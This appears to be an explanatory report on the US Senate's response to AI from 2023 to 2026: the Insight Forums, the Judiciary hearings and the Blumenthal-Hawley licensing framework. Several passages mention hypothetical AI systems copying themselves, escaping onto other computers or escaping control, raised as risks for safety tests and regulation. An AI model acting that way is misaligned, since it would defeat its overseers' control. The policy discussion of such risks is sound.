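# The Senate AI Insight Forums and the US congressional response to the 2023 surge of attention to AI

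## How Congress makes law and how AI reached its agenda

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence that US senators held with invited guests between September and December 2023. Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat and then the Senate majority leader, hosted them with Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. In May 2024 the four senators, known as the working group, published a 31-page roadmap for AI policy. The forums were part of a wider burst of activity in Congress, which included televised hearings with the heads of AI companies and several hundred bills. By December 2026 Congress had passed a few narrow laws on AI, but none that imposed safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Presidents of both parties had also acted on AI under their own authority.

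### From bill to law

Most bills never become law. A Congress lasts two years, and any bill not enacted by the end of it expires, so its sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the next one. The forums and the roadmap fell in the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025. The 119th runs to January 2027.

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the usual stages. A bill that starts in the Senate goes first to a committee, almost always just the one responsible for the bill's main subject. The committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which bills it will spend time on. The chair may hold a hearing, where witnesses speak and answer questions, but a bill can advance without one. It normally needs a markup, where committee members vote on amendments and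 then on whether to send the bill to the full Senate. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect a majority for the bill, so a bill can fail at this stage without anyone voting against it.

A bill that passes markup joins a calendar of measures eligible for debate, but many are never taken up. In practice, the majority leader proposes which ones the Senate considers. Schumer held that post until January 2025, when Republicans gained the majority and John Thune of South Dakota succeeded him.

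The quick way to pass a bill in the Senate is by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up and pass the bill, and if nobody objects, it passes without a recorded vote. Any senator can block this, often just by telling the leader in advance that they object, which is called placing a hold.

The slow way to pass a bill in the Senate is through cloture, a vote to end debate. No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can prolong it, or threaten to, until supporters find a supermajority. Sixteen senators sign a cloture motion, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If three-fifths agree, usually 60 of the 100, at most 30 more hours of consideration remain before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. On a contested bill, the leader may have to repeat this process, first to bring the bill up and then to finish it. Neither party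 held 60 seats in the 118th Congress or the 119th. A contested AI bill therefore needs votes from both parties and days of floor time that the leader could use for nominations or the budget.

The House must then pass the same text. It moves faster than the Senate because its rules favor the majority. Most bills there pass with 40 minutes of debate and a two-thirds vote, and the majority's leaders largely write the terms for the rest. If the House changes the bill, the two chambers must agree on one text before it can go to the president, who has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber and seldom succeeds.

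Sponsors of smaller measures can avoid much of this by attaching their text to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact whatever happens, such as the annual defense authorization act or a government funding bill. Much AI law has passed this way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Congress enacted fewer than 30 AI measures between 2017 and May 2025, nearly half of them as provisions in defense or funding laws. Even the broadest, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a White House office and an advisory committee, was one division of a defense act. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that the defense act for 2026 also included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A sponsor who takes this route depends on the few members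 who negotiate the final text, and they can drop a provision without a vote.

An authorization is a law that permits a program and often names a sum for it, but the money itself comes from an appropriation, which Congress passes in separate funding bills, normally every year. A program can therefore exist in law for years with a fraction of its authorized sum, or with nothing. Congress also sometimes funds a body that it has never established by statute. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) described the fiscal 2026 funding package as it moved through Congress. The package included up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Such money pays for staff and testing but does not oblige any company to hand over a model.

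### A subject without a committee

The Senate rule that sends each bill to a single committee works well enough for farm subsidies but is harder to apply to AI, which involves several committees' subjects. Faked videos of candidates fall to the Rules Committee, which handles elections, while copyright belongs to the Judiciary Committee and the testing of commercial models fits best with the Commerce Committee. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* counts more than two dozen congressional committees with a claim on AI.

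The committees also moved at different speeds. In May 2024 Schumer told the Washington AI Network (2024), a discussion group with a podcast, that the Commerce, Rules and Homeland Security committees were well along with legislation, and that the committees for health, housing and education were further behind. A single comprehensive bill would have had to satisfy the chairs of all these committees, or pass through one committee that would then be legislating on the others' subjects.

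The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said it was formed partly because AI did not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction, and that it meant to complement the committees' work. It was an informal group of four senators that could convene people and publish recommendations, but could not mark up a bill or report one to the floor.

### What would count as a frontier-AI statute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People can adapt a general-purpose model to a wide range of tasks, from drafting contracts to writing software. Because the most capable models change over time, bills often define frontier models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

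A frontier-AI statute is a federal law that places binding safety duties on the developers of frontier AI models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a state-level example that requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). A federal law with the same duties would be a frontier-AI statute, but Congress has not enacted one.

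Several similar federal measures do not meet the definition. The Take It Down Act of 2025 is a binding federal law, but its duties fall on people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and on the platforms that host them. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2026 does concern frontier developers. However, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reported that it called on them to submit advanced models for voluntary review, and any later president can revoke an order. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). It would come close to meeting the definition if it passed, but it has only been introduced and is not binding.

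### From ChatGPT to the majority leader's office

Congress had been legislating on AI before most of the public took an interest in it. Laurie Harris, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, counted at least 75 bills in the Congress of 2021 and 2022 that focused on AI or included provisions on it. Six became law. The earlier laws mostly dealt with federal research and the government's own use of AI (Harris, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*).

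On 30 November 2022 the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent text on request. The underlying technique was several years old, but now anyone with a browser could try it, including senators and their staff.

Two public statements then put the dangers of AI in front of politicians. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk, but no leading laboratory paused its training.

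On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time the heads of the leading companies signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had testified before a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed. The statement was easier to sign than the pause letter because it proposed no specific measures, but for the same reason it gave senators no guidance on what to put in a bill.

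It is hard to establish how much either text influenced the Senate. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer said that he and his staff had met close to 100 chief executives, academics and others over several weeks. He spoke in early May, on the day the White House received the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. His effort therefore predates the extinction statement and began around the time of the pause letter. The worry did reach him in some form, because his June list of topics for the forums included "doomsday scenarios".

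### The all-senators briefings

Schumer began by educating his colleagues. In a letter of 6 June, Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) invited every senator to three private briefings. The first would cover what AI could do at the time. The second would cover the next decade of AI and how the United States could keep its lead. The third, which was classified, would cover how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies used AI and what they knew about adversaries' capabilities. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing Historic and Vital All Senators Briefings* that the Senate had never before held a briefing on AI for all its members.

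The first briefing took place in mid-June. The next day, in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Vital All-Senators Briefing*, Schumer, who had organized it, reported a strong turnout from both parties and a mood of "urgency and humility", but he provided no attendance list. The other two followed in July. The law firm Akin Gump's *Senate Convenes Second and Third AI Briefings* (2023) lists Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, among the speakers at the classified session on 11 July. Afterwards Schumer said comprehensive legislation would take "not years, and not days and weeks, but months". Ten months later, when an interviewer for the Washington AI Network reminded him of the promise, he answered that the work was still in the months category.

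### The SAFE Innovation Framework

On 21 June, between the first and second briefings, Schumer presented his goals for AI legislation, the SAFE Innovation Framework, in a speech at CSIS (2023), a national security think tank in Washington. Innovation was to be the "north star", and the four letters of SAFE stood for the conditions that would make it safe.

In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer said the S stood for security, by which he meant both keeping advanced AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries and rogue groups and protecting workers from losing their livelihoods to it. A, for accountability, covered companies that might use AI to track children, exploit people with addictions or discriminate in hiring, as well as credit and payment for artists and inventors. F stood for the foundations of democracy, above all elections, which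 he thought fabricated footage could discredit as early as 2024.

E was for explainability, meaning that a user should be able to learn why a system gave one answer and not another. Schumer thought this was perhaps the most important of the four and also the hardest, since even experts often cannot say why a model produces what it does. He did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, so he asked them to take the lead in finding a solution. The framework's central demand therefore depended on an unsolved research problem, which Congress could fund but could hardly order anyone to solve by a given date. The speech also did not specify which models a law should cover, what their developers would have to do or which agency would check compliance.

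In the second half of the speech, Schumer turned to procedure. In an ordinary hearing, witnesses read opening statements, and then each member asks questions for five minutes, often on a different subject from the last. Schumer argued that Congress would never arrive at the right AI policies this way. He said Congress didn't have decades of earlier law to build on, as it does for health care or defense, and even the experts were unsure which questions policymakers should be asking. The technology would also have changed by the time Congress acted. He proposed a series of AI Insight Forums, which would put developers, critics, union leaders and security experts in one room to argue with each other and look for agreement while senators listened.

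He added that the committees would remain the key drivers of legislation and that success was "not guaranteed". His complaint about hearings was fair, but it concerned how senators learn. The forums would not change what happens to a bill at markup or on the floor.

### How large the surge was

The number of witnesses who testified about AI before congressional committees is a fair measure of the change. Stanford HAI counted 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, and there were still 102 in 2025. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists 171 AI-related bills proposed in Congress in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times the figure for 2022. Introducing a bill takes a member very little effort, so these totals are better evidence of interest than of intention to legislate. Four AI-related bills passed both chambers in 2024, fewer than one for every fifty proposed. The number of provisions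 enacted is probably somewhat higher, because the count treats a defense act with several AI sections as a single bill.

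## The 2023 hearings with AI company leaders and the licensing proposal

The most concrete plan of 2023 for regulating frontier AI came out of ordinary Senate hearings, the format that Schumer thought would never lead to the right policies. The Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held three, on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September. Its chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, were former state attorneys general who thought Congress had failed badly on social media. By September they were proposing to require companies to get a government license to develop the most capable models.

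### Altman asks for a license

Fortune (2023) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dined with dozens of members of Congress the night before he testified, and that several told CNBC his comments had impressed them. Blumenthal opened the hearing the next morning by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, spoken in a clone of his voice. The voice-cloning software had been trained on his floor speeches.

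*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the exchanges that followed. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules they would impose if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency that licensed any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses. He would also write safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers, and require audits by independent experts. When Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer such rules, Altman replied that he loved his current job.

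Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a persistent critic of systems like ChatGPT, wanted something similar, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Outside reviewers would examine a system before its widespread release, and an agency would monitor it afterwards and could order it off the market. He also wanted public money for research on making AI trustworthy.

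Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both. She argued for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The strictest rules would cover the riskiest uses, and companies would have to assess their systems' performance in those uses, including any bias. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked if the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so, but allowed that some tools might need a license. Later, when Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed her, she agreed that she could imagine a need for a specialized monitoring agency. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that IBM's approach is hard to apply to general-purpose tools, because people can use the same tool to write a joke or to commit election fraud.

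Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. The law firm Pillsbury counted him, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch of Vermont among the senators who supported a federal AI agency that day. This level of agreement was unusual, but much of it rested on a loose comparison with nuclear power plants. Senators spent most of their time on other subjects, including elections, copyright in country music, local newspapers, privacy and jobs. Near the end, Altman said the discussion had mostly concerned current risks and asked senators to spend time on more capable systems too.

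Senator Josh Hawley was more interested in lawsuits than licenses. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), from his office, put election integrity and company liability in its headline. He also asked about the six-month pause demanded in the Future of Life Institute's letter. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Marcus had signed the letter, but he too thought the priority was to hold back mass deployment until developers could show their systems were safe.

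### Testing before release or recall afterwards

The second hearing took place four days after seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Blumenthal called the commitments unspecific and unenforceable, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024). In May he had warned that a new regulatory agency could easily fail, but now he wanted one that would enforce rules and pay for research into countermeasures against AI systems that escaped control.

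Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, gave the most specific warning of the three hearings. His company had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Some steps require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and they found that the AI tools of 2023 could supply part of it, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that AI tools might supply all of it within two to three years, and he urged Congress to have controls in place by 2025 or 2026.

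The forecast was roughly right about timing, at least in the companies' judgment. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training who were seeking such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Neither company had shown that a novice could build a weapon this way.

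Amodei asked Congress to secure the supply chain for chips and models, require safety tests before any public release, and fund the science of testing. Outside testers and government security experts would take part in the tests. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran the tests, as long as it happened quickly.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a founder of modern machine learning, wanted licenses for people as well as organizations. License holders would have to evaluate and reduce harm and give independent auditors access. He also favored a single agency, arguing that Congress could not foresee every rule it would need in three years and that the country needed one voice in talks with other governments. His estimate that good regulation might cut the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of 100 is best read as a guess.

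Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also supported licensing and an agency, but he focused more on what happens after release. He wanted the government to list unacceptable behaviors, such as helping terrorists build biological weapons, breaking into other computers or defaming real people. If a system did any of these things, its developer would have to withdraw it until the company could show that it would never do so again. Russell expected the fear of losing a product, or even the business, to push companies to find out how their models worked.

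A recall suits limited, reversible harms such as defamation, but it is a poor defense against a pandemic, so Amodei wanted tests first. He still accepted recalls as a backup, because the science of testing was immature and officials would eventually approve something unsafe. All three witnesses agreed that companies should have to report serious incidents, which no law then required.

Hawley spent much of his time asking who would own the technology. He pressed Amodei on Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly $300 million for at least a tenth of the company, and said that control of AI by a handful of corporations was the true nightmare. He also doubted that the Senate would act, saying that in his time there he had heard much talk about the big technology companies but seen "absolutely zero movement" to bring serious legislation to the floor. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was more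 hopeful, but warned that the bipartisan mood could give way to partisanship and inaction if senators did not act soon.

### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley published their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act a few days before the third hearing. It was an outline for a bill, without the definitions and procedures that a bill needs. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, divided it into five parts:

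1. An independent oversight body would license the developers of certain models. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), these were "sophisticated general purpose AI models", with GPT-4 as the example, and models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The law firm Crowell noted that the body could audit applicants and work with other enforcement agencies. License holders would have to register information about their models and run programs for risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting.
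2. Companies would be liable for harm. The oversight body could act against them, and so could individuals, through a private right of action, which is a right to sue under the new law. Congress would also make clear that AI companies could not shelter behind Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.
3. The government would restrict exports of advanced AI technology to China, Russia and other adversaries.
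4. Developers would disclose the limits of their models and give researchers access to data. People would have a right to know when they were dealing with AI, with watermarks as one means.
5. Consumers would gain more control over their personal data, and there would be strict limits on AI products for children.

The licensing part would have made the framework a frontier-AI statute if Congress had enacted it. The other four parts covered concerns senators had raised since May, and several could have passed without a licensing requirement.

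At the hearing on 12 September, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, endorsed almost all of the plan. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he compared the license to a driver's license, since a company would need it before making an advanced model available. He also asked for "safety brakes" to shut down AI that controlled systems such as an electrical grid or a water supply. But he thought one agency could not do everything, and that the FDA, for instance, should continue to approve drugs and learn to assess the AI involved.

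William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, whose chips companies use to train most large models, was much less enthusiastic. He was open to stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, a position closer to IBM's than to Altman's. He dismissed the fear behind frontier regulation, calling uncontrollable general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". He said that an AI model takes an input and produces an output, so it can do no grievous harm as long as a human stands between its output and anything dangerous. Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally's argument depends on people choosing to keep that human in place, and in May Marcus had described developers connecting language models to the internet so that the models could act with less supervision.

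Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that the framework did not go far enough. He said that audits, assessments and certifications were necessary "half measures" that companies tend to reduce to box-checking. He wanted Congress to regulate how companies design AI systems, impose duties of loyalty and care on them, and ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and predictive policing. Smith told the senators that Hartzog was right about half measures and that they should therefore go ahead with their framework. However, a license that depends on audits is close to what Hartzog was warning about.

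The senators again raised issues other than frontier AI. Hawley asked Smith how Microsoft checked the ages of children who used its chatbot and whether engineers in China could access their data. Klobuchar talked about a bill that she, Hawley and two colleagues had introduced that day to ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates.

### How a license would work

The witnesses and the framework leave a reasonably clear outline of a licensing system, with gaps at several important points.

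A licensing law would need a test for which models it covered. Altman told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the easiest test was the amount of computing power used in training, with a threshold that officials would adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a test of capability, such as whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. A capability test would track the danger better, but a developer could apply it only once there was a model to test, whereas it would know its computing budget before training began. The framework gave GPT-4 as an example of a covered model but set no threshold. A fixed threshold at GPT-4's level would soon have covered many cheaper models too.

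It was also unclear what a company would need permission to do. Altman spoke of licensing "development and release", and at different points mentioned standards a model should meet before training and before deployment. Smith described a check before release. Marcus worried mainly about systems that reach 100 million people without outside review, and thought a developer might reasonably try a system on a million people first. The choice matters because a license for release alone would not cover a model that its developer used only internally, or one that a foreign government stole.

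Under Marcus's proposal, a developer applying for a license would have to persuade outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms, as a drug company does. Altman proposed set tests, with independent auditors to confirm the results. Amodei warned that under any such system, officials who cannot measure a danger will become "a rubber stamp". Results also depend on who does the testing. Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts for months, while Blumenthal had heard that another company gave the same job to graduate students.

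Finally, the agency would decide whether to license the model. It could refuse, which would keep the model off the market, or revoke the license later. Graham liked revocation because a company that could lose its business would have a reason to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should have that power. But at the hearing Altman gave only examples of tests and did not say what result should count as a failure. Nuclear regulators have numerical limits for risk. Russell recalled that the accepted risk of a major core accident had gone from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 million, and said the corresponding science for AI was in its infancy.

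### Capture, open models and missing expertise

Senators from both parties raised the objection of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The suspicion was an obvious one, since a market leader was asking for licenses. Hawley said capture had been the history of American agencies for a hundred years. Marcus described a version without corrupt officials, in which compliance is so expensive that only large companies can afford it, and the rules protect them from competitors while looking like safety policy.

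Altman replied that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, with lighter rules for start-ups and independent researchers. This would limit the cost to small firms as long as the threshold stayed high. It would do less to prevent industry capture of the agency, because he also expected that very few companies would ever be able to train frontier models. The regulator would deal repeatedly with the same few firms and would probably hire from them. The framework tried to address this risk with conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff.

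Hawley instead proposed letting injured people sue, which does not depend on an agency's independence. Marcus thought litigation was too slow, since a case can take a decade, but he did not want to rule it out. By July, Blumenthal had adopted private lawsuits as a check on regulatory capture, and the three witnesses nodded when he asked for their support. Lawsuits work best when someone can identify the injury and the company responsible, so they suit cases of deepfakes or bad medical advice much better than a catastrophe.

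The dispute over open models, whose developers publish the trained system for anyone to download and alter, was more fundamental. Marcus and Altman both worried about burdening the people who build such models, and Altman would have exempted the less capable ones. Amodei agreed that small and medium open models were mostly beneficial and thought even the largest then available posed limited risks, but he worried about future models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user, but it can do none of this once it has published the model. Revocation and recall, the main sanctions in every version of the plan, would then be useless. A license for frontier models would therefore have to prevent some open releases altogether, and Bengio urged the government to stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models.

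Dally thought it was too late for this. He argued that AI algorithms were public, many models were already open, and no country or company controlled a chokepoint, so American rules would achieve little without cooperation from abroad. Altman, by contrast, had argued in May that the chip supply chain gave the United States enough power to set international standards. Nvidia had a commercial interest in the question because controls on chips would restrict its sales. On the facts of 2023, Altman had the better case for frontier models, which took huge numbers of specialized chips to train, while Dally's argument was stronger for less advanced models.

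Montgomery argued that existing agencies already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new one would delay action on present harms. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, replied that those agencies were under-resourced and lacked many of the powers they needed, and she agreed. Blumenthal said in May that new agencies would have the same problem without money and scientific expertise. Congress could create ten of them, he said, but the companies would "run circles around 'em". Russell estimated that start-ups pursuing general AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, roughly ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. He thought recalls would overcome this funding gap by making companies spend their own money on safety. The agency would still need enough expertise to tell whether a company had fixed the fault.

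### From licensing to a light touch

According to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. That did not happen. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as a proposal in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, based on a copy from September 2024. The two senators never introduced the whole framework as a bill in that Congress, though they had already put its Section 230 provision into a separate bill in the summer of 2023. The framework's breadth probably made it harder to advance, since export controls fall under the Senate Banking Committee and much of consumer protection falls under Commerce. In 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a narrower bill centered on mandatory testing.

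By then Altman, the industry's best-known advocate of licensing, had changed his position. On 8 May 2025, almost two years after his first appearance, he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz. He said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI, and he favored a single, light-touch federal approach. That March, OpenAI had asked the White House for a voluntary partnership between government and industry.

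Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimonies are hard but not impossible to reconcile. In 2023 he said that licensing was meant for future systems, and that one danger of a badly designed agency was that America could lose its lead to China. In 2025 he could say that this danger had grown. But the models had also come closer to the thresholds he had proposed, including help with biological agents, which by his earlier reasoning strengthened the case for licensing. OpenAI's commercial interests had grown too, and his testimony does not show how much they influenced him.

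Anthropic's position changed less. In June 2025 Amodei called in the *New York Times* for a federal transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test for serious risks and what they do about them. This requirement would still be binding, but it was lighter than the one he proposed to senators in 2023, which would have required new models to pass safety tests before public release.

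## How the nine Insight Forums were run

On 13 September 2023, the day after Blumenthal and Hawley's third hearing, 22 guests met senators in the Kennedy Caucus Room for the first AI Insight Forum. The guests included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. More than 65 senators came, about two-thirds of the chamber. The senators could listen but not ask questions, and the hosts did not admit the public or the press. Eight more forums followed by 6 December. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) gives the fullest account of the forums, combining guest lists and official statements with interviews of attendees.

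### The format

The forums' four hosts, two from each party, chose the guests and set the subjects, so neither party controlled the invitations alone. A senator who thought a guest list was lopsided had no formal way to change it, because the forums were not hearings and did not have to follow the rules for hearings. Those rules normally require a Senate committee to hold its hearings in public and allow the minority party to call some witnesses of its own.

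| Forum | Date (2023) | Subject | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening discussion | 22 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses, such as finance and health | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Democracy and elections | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright | 19 |
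| 8 | 6 December | Risk, alignment and doomsday scenarios | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 |

The first forum had six hours and the second had three. Later sessions were shorter. The fourth had two hours for 16 guests, and the sixth and eighth each had two hours, one for each half of their subject. If the others also ran for about two hours, the whole series took some 23 hours, or roughly eight minutes per guest, including the time senators spent talking. Dominique Harrison of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, who attended the fourth forum, said she had no time to raise her hand again about bias in lending. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wrote back "EVERYTHING" when Miller asked what else she wished the group had discussed.

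Schumer usually opened with prepared remarks and then asked the guests questions. At the eighth forum, he asked all 17 guests for their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the odds they gave of a disastrous or a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). Each had 30 seconds or less to answer. The group then spent an hour discussing the risks and an hour discussing ways to reduce them.

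Guests could answer each other directly, which made the forums closer than a hearing to the argument among experts that Schumer had promised in June. The format also gave the person running the meeting a lot of influence. In his opening remarks at the ninth forum, which were about 450 words long, Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times. He then asked Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, the first few questions, which were about the need for AI in defense and intelligence. Most of the industry guests, like Schmidt, called for more government money.

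An open discussion can also give some speakers more time than others. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, spoke for a notable share of the time. He described how his software had been used to find child predators and identify Russian soldiers in Ukraine. A labor leader replied that facial recognition had also been used to watch workers and identify protesters.

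Senators seem to have participated more in the later sessions. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said senators at the sixth forum were very interested in how to divide liability among the companies that supply the data, build the model and sell the final product.

Schumer's office published the guest lists, the hosts' opening remarks and many of the written statements guests submitted in advance, but the Senate did not publish a transcript or a recording. The public therefore has to rely on guests' recollections of what they said, what senators asked and which arguments went unanswered.

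### Who was in the room

The guest lists add up to 165 places, but at most 163 people filled them because two attended twice. Schmidt attended the first and ninth forums, and Amanda Ballantyne, director of a technology institute run by the union federation AFL-CIO, attended the second and eighth.

Technology companies dominated the first forum, where around 60 percent of the guests were public figures from well-known technology firms. The forums as a whole had the same reputation, but over the first six, Miller counted 44 of 108 guests from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The civil society guests came from labor unions and from think tanks ranging from the Center for American Progress on the left to the Heritage Foundation on the right.

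After the first forum, about 31 of the next 86 guests came from industry, a little over a third. The series as a whole was therefore better balanced than its reputation suggests. But most senators attended only the first forum, which had one of the panels most heavily weighted toward industry.

The ninth forum was also lopsided, with at least 11 of its 21 guests working for companies, an investment firm or a trade association. They included the heads of the defense contractors Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Brennan Center for Justice and one union provided most of the counterweight.

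Labor unions supplied 13 of the first 127 guests. Five of the 13 attended the workforce forum, where they made up a third of the guests. After the second forum, the writer and director Justine Bateman pointed out that only one of the 43 guests so far was an artist, the Writers Guild president Meredith Stiehm. But the seventh forum included a musician and officials of the unions for actors, film crews and journalists.

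The guest lists for the second to ninth forums include nobody then serving in a federal agency, though they do include a retired general, a former senator and a former secretary of homeland security. The only officials in office were Michigan's secretary of state and Utah's lieutenant governor, who came to discuss elections. Senators can question agency officials at any hearing, so the absence of these officials did not seriously limit what senators could learn. But when guests disagreed about whether AI needed a new regulator, nobody from the existing regulators was there to explain what those agencies could and could not do.

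Attendance by senators fell quickly. Miller lists 11 senators, besides the hosts, who attended at least part of one of the two forums on 8 November. Five came on 29 November. Two came to the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk: Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California, both Democrats. Five came to the ninth forum, later that day.

The forums were meant to build agreement among senators of both parties, but few Republican senators attended after September. Fifteen senators other than the hosts appear on the lists for the last five forums, and only one, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, was a Republican. A contested bill would have needed at least nine Republican votes to reach 60. Senators could also follow the forums through their staff, who attended the sessions, and the eighth was more crowded than usual. Staff attendance may have mattered, because staff do much of the drafting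 of bills.

### The dispute over closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum and called closed sessions for large technology companies a "terrible precedent". She asked why even the press could not come in. Hawley stayed away, objecting that the Senate was inviting the biggest technology companies to advise it in private. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, complained that many of the guests worked for industries that stood to profit from weak rules, while people AI had already harmed had too little say.

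In June 2023, before the forums began, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group in Washington, and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Schumer to object that his briefings for senators were private. They supported his goal of bipartisan legislation but asked him to release the briefing materials and open future meetings to the public.

The center's Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, when Senate Democrats were about to choose a leader. They point out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though it dealt with terrorism and national security, and they think the Senate could have done the same for AI.

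The hosts replied that guests and senators would speak more candidly without cameras, and that the forums would inform the work of the committees, which would still hold public hearings and write the bills.

Some evidence supports the claim about candor. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected the first forum to be a "nothingburger" but had learned a lot. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, found guests at the fourth forum more concrete than President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days earlier. People at that forum also told Miller that the format let guests speak more freely than a hearing would.

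However, witnesses also spoke candidly at the public hearings in 2023. Altman asked for his own company to be licensed, and Dally dismissed the senators' worst fear as science fiction. It is hard to find anything more candid in the accounts of the forums.

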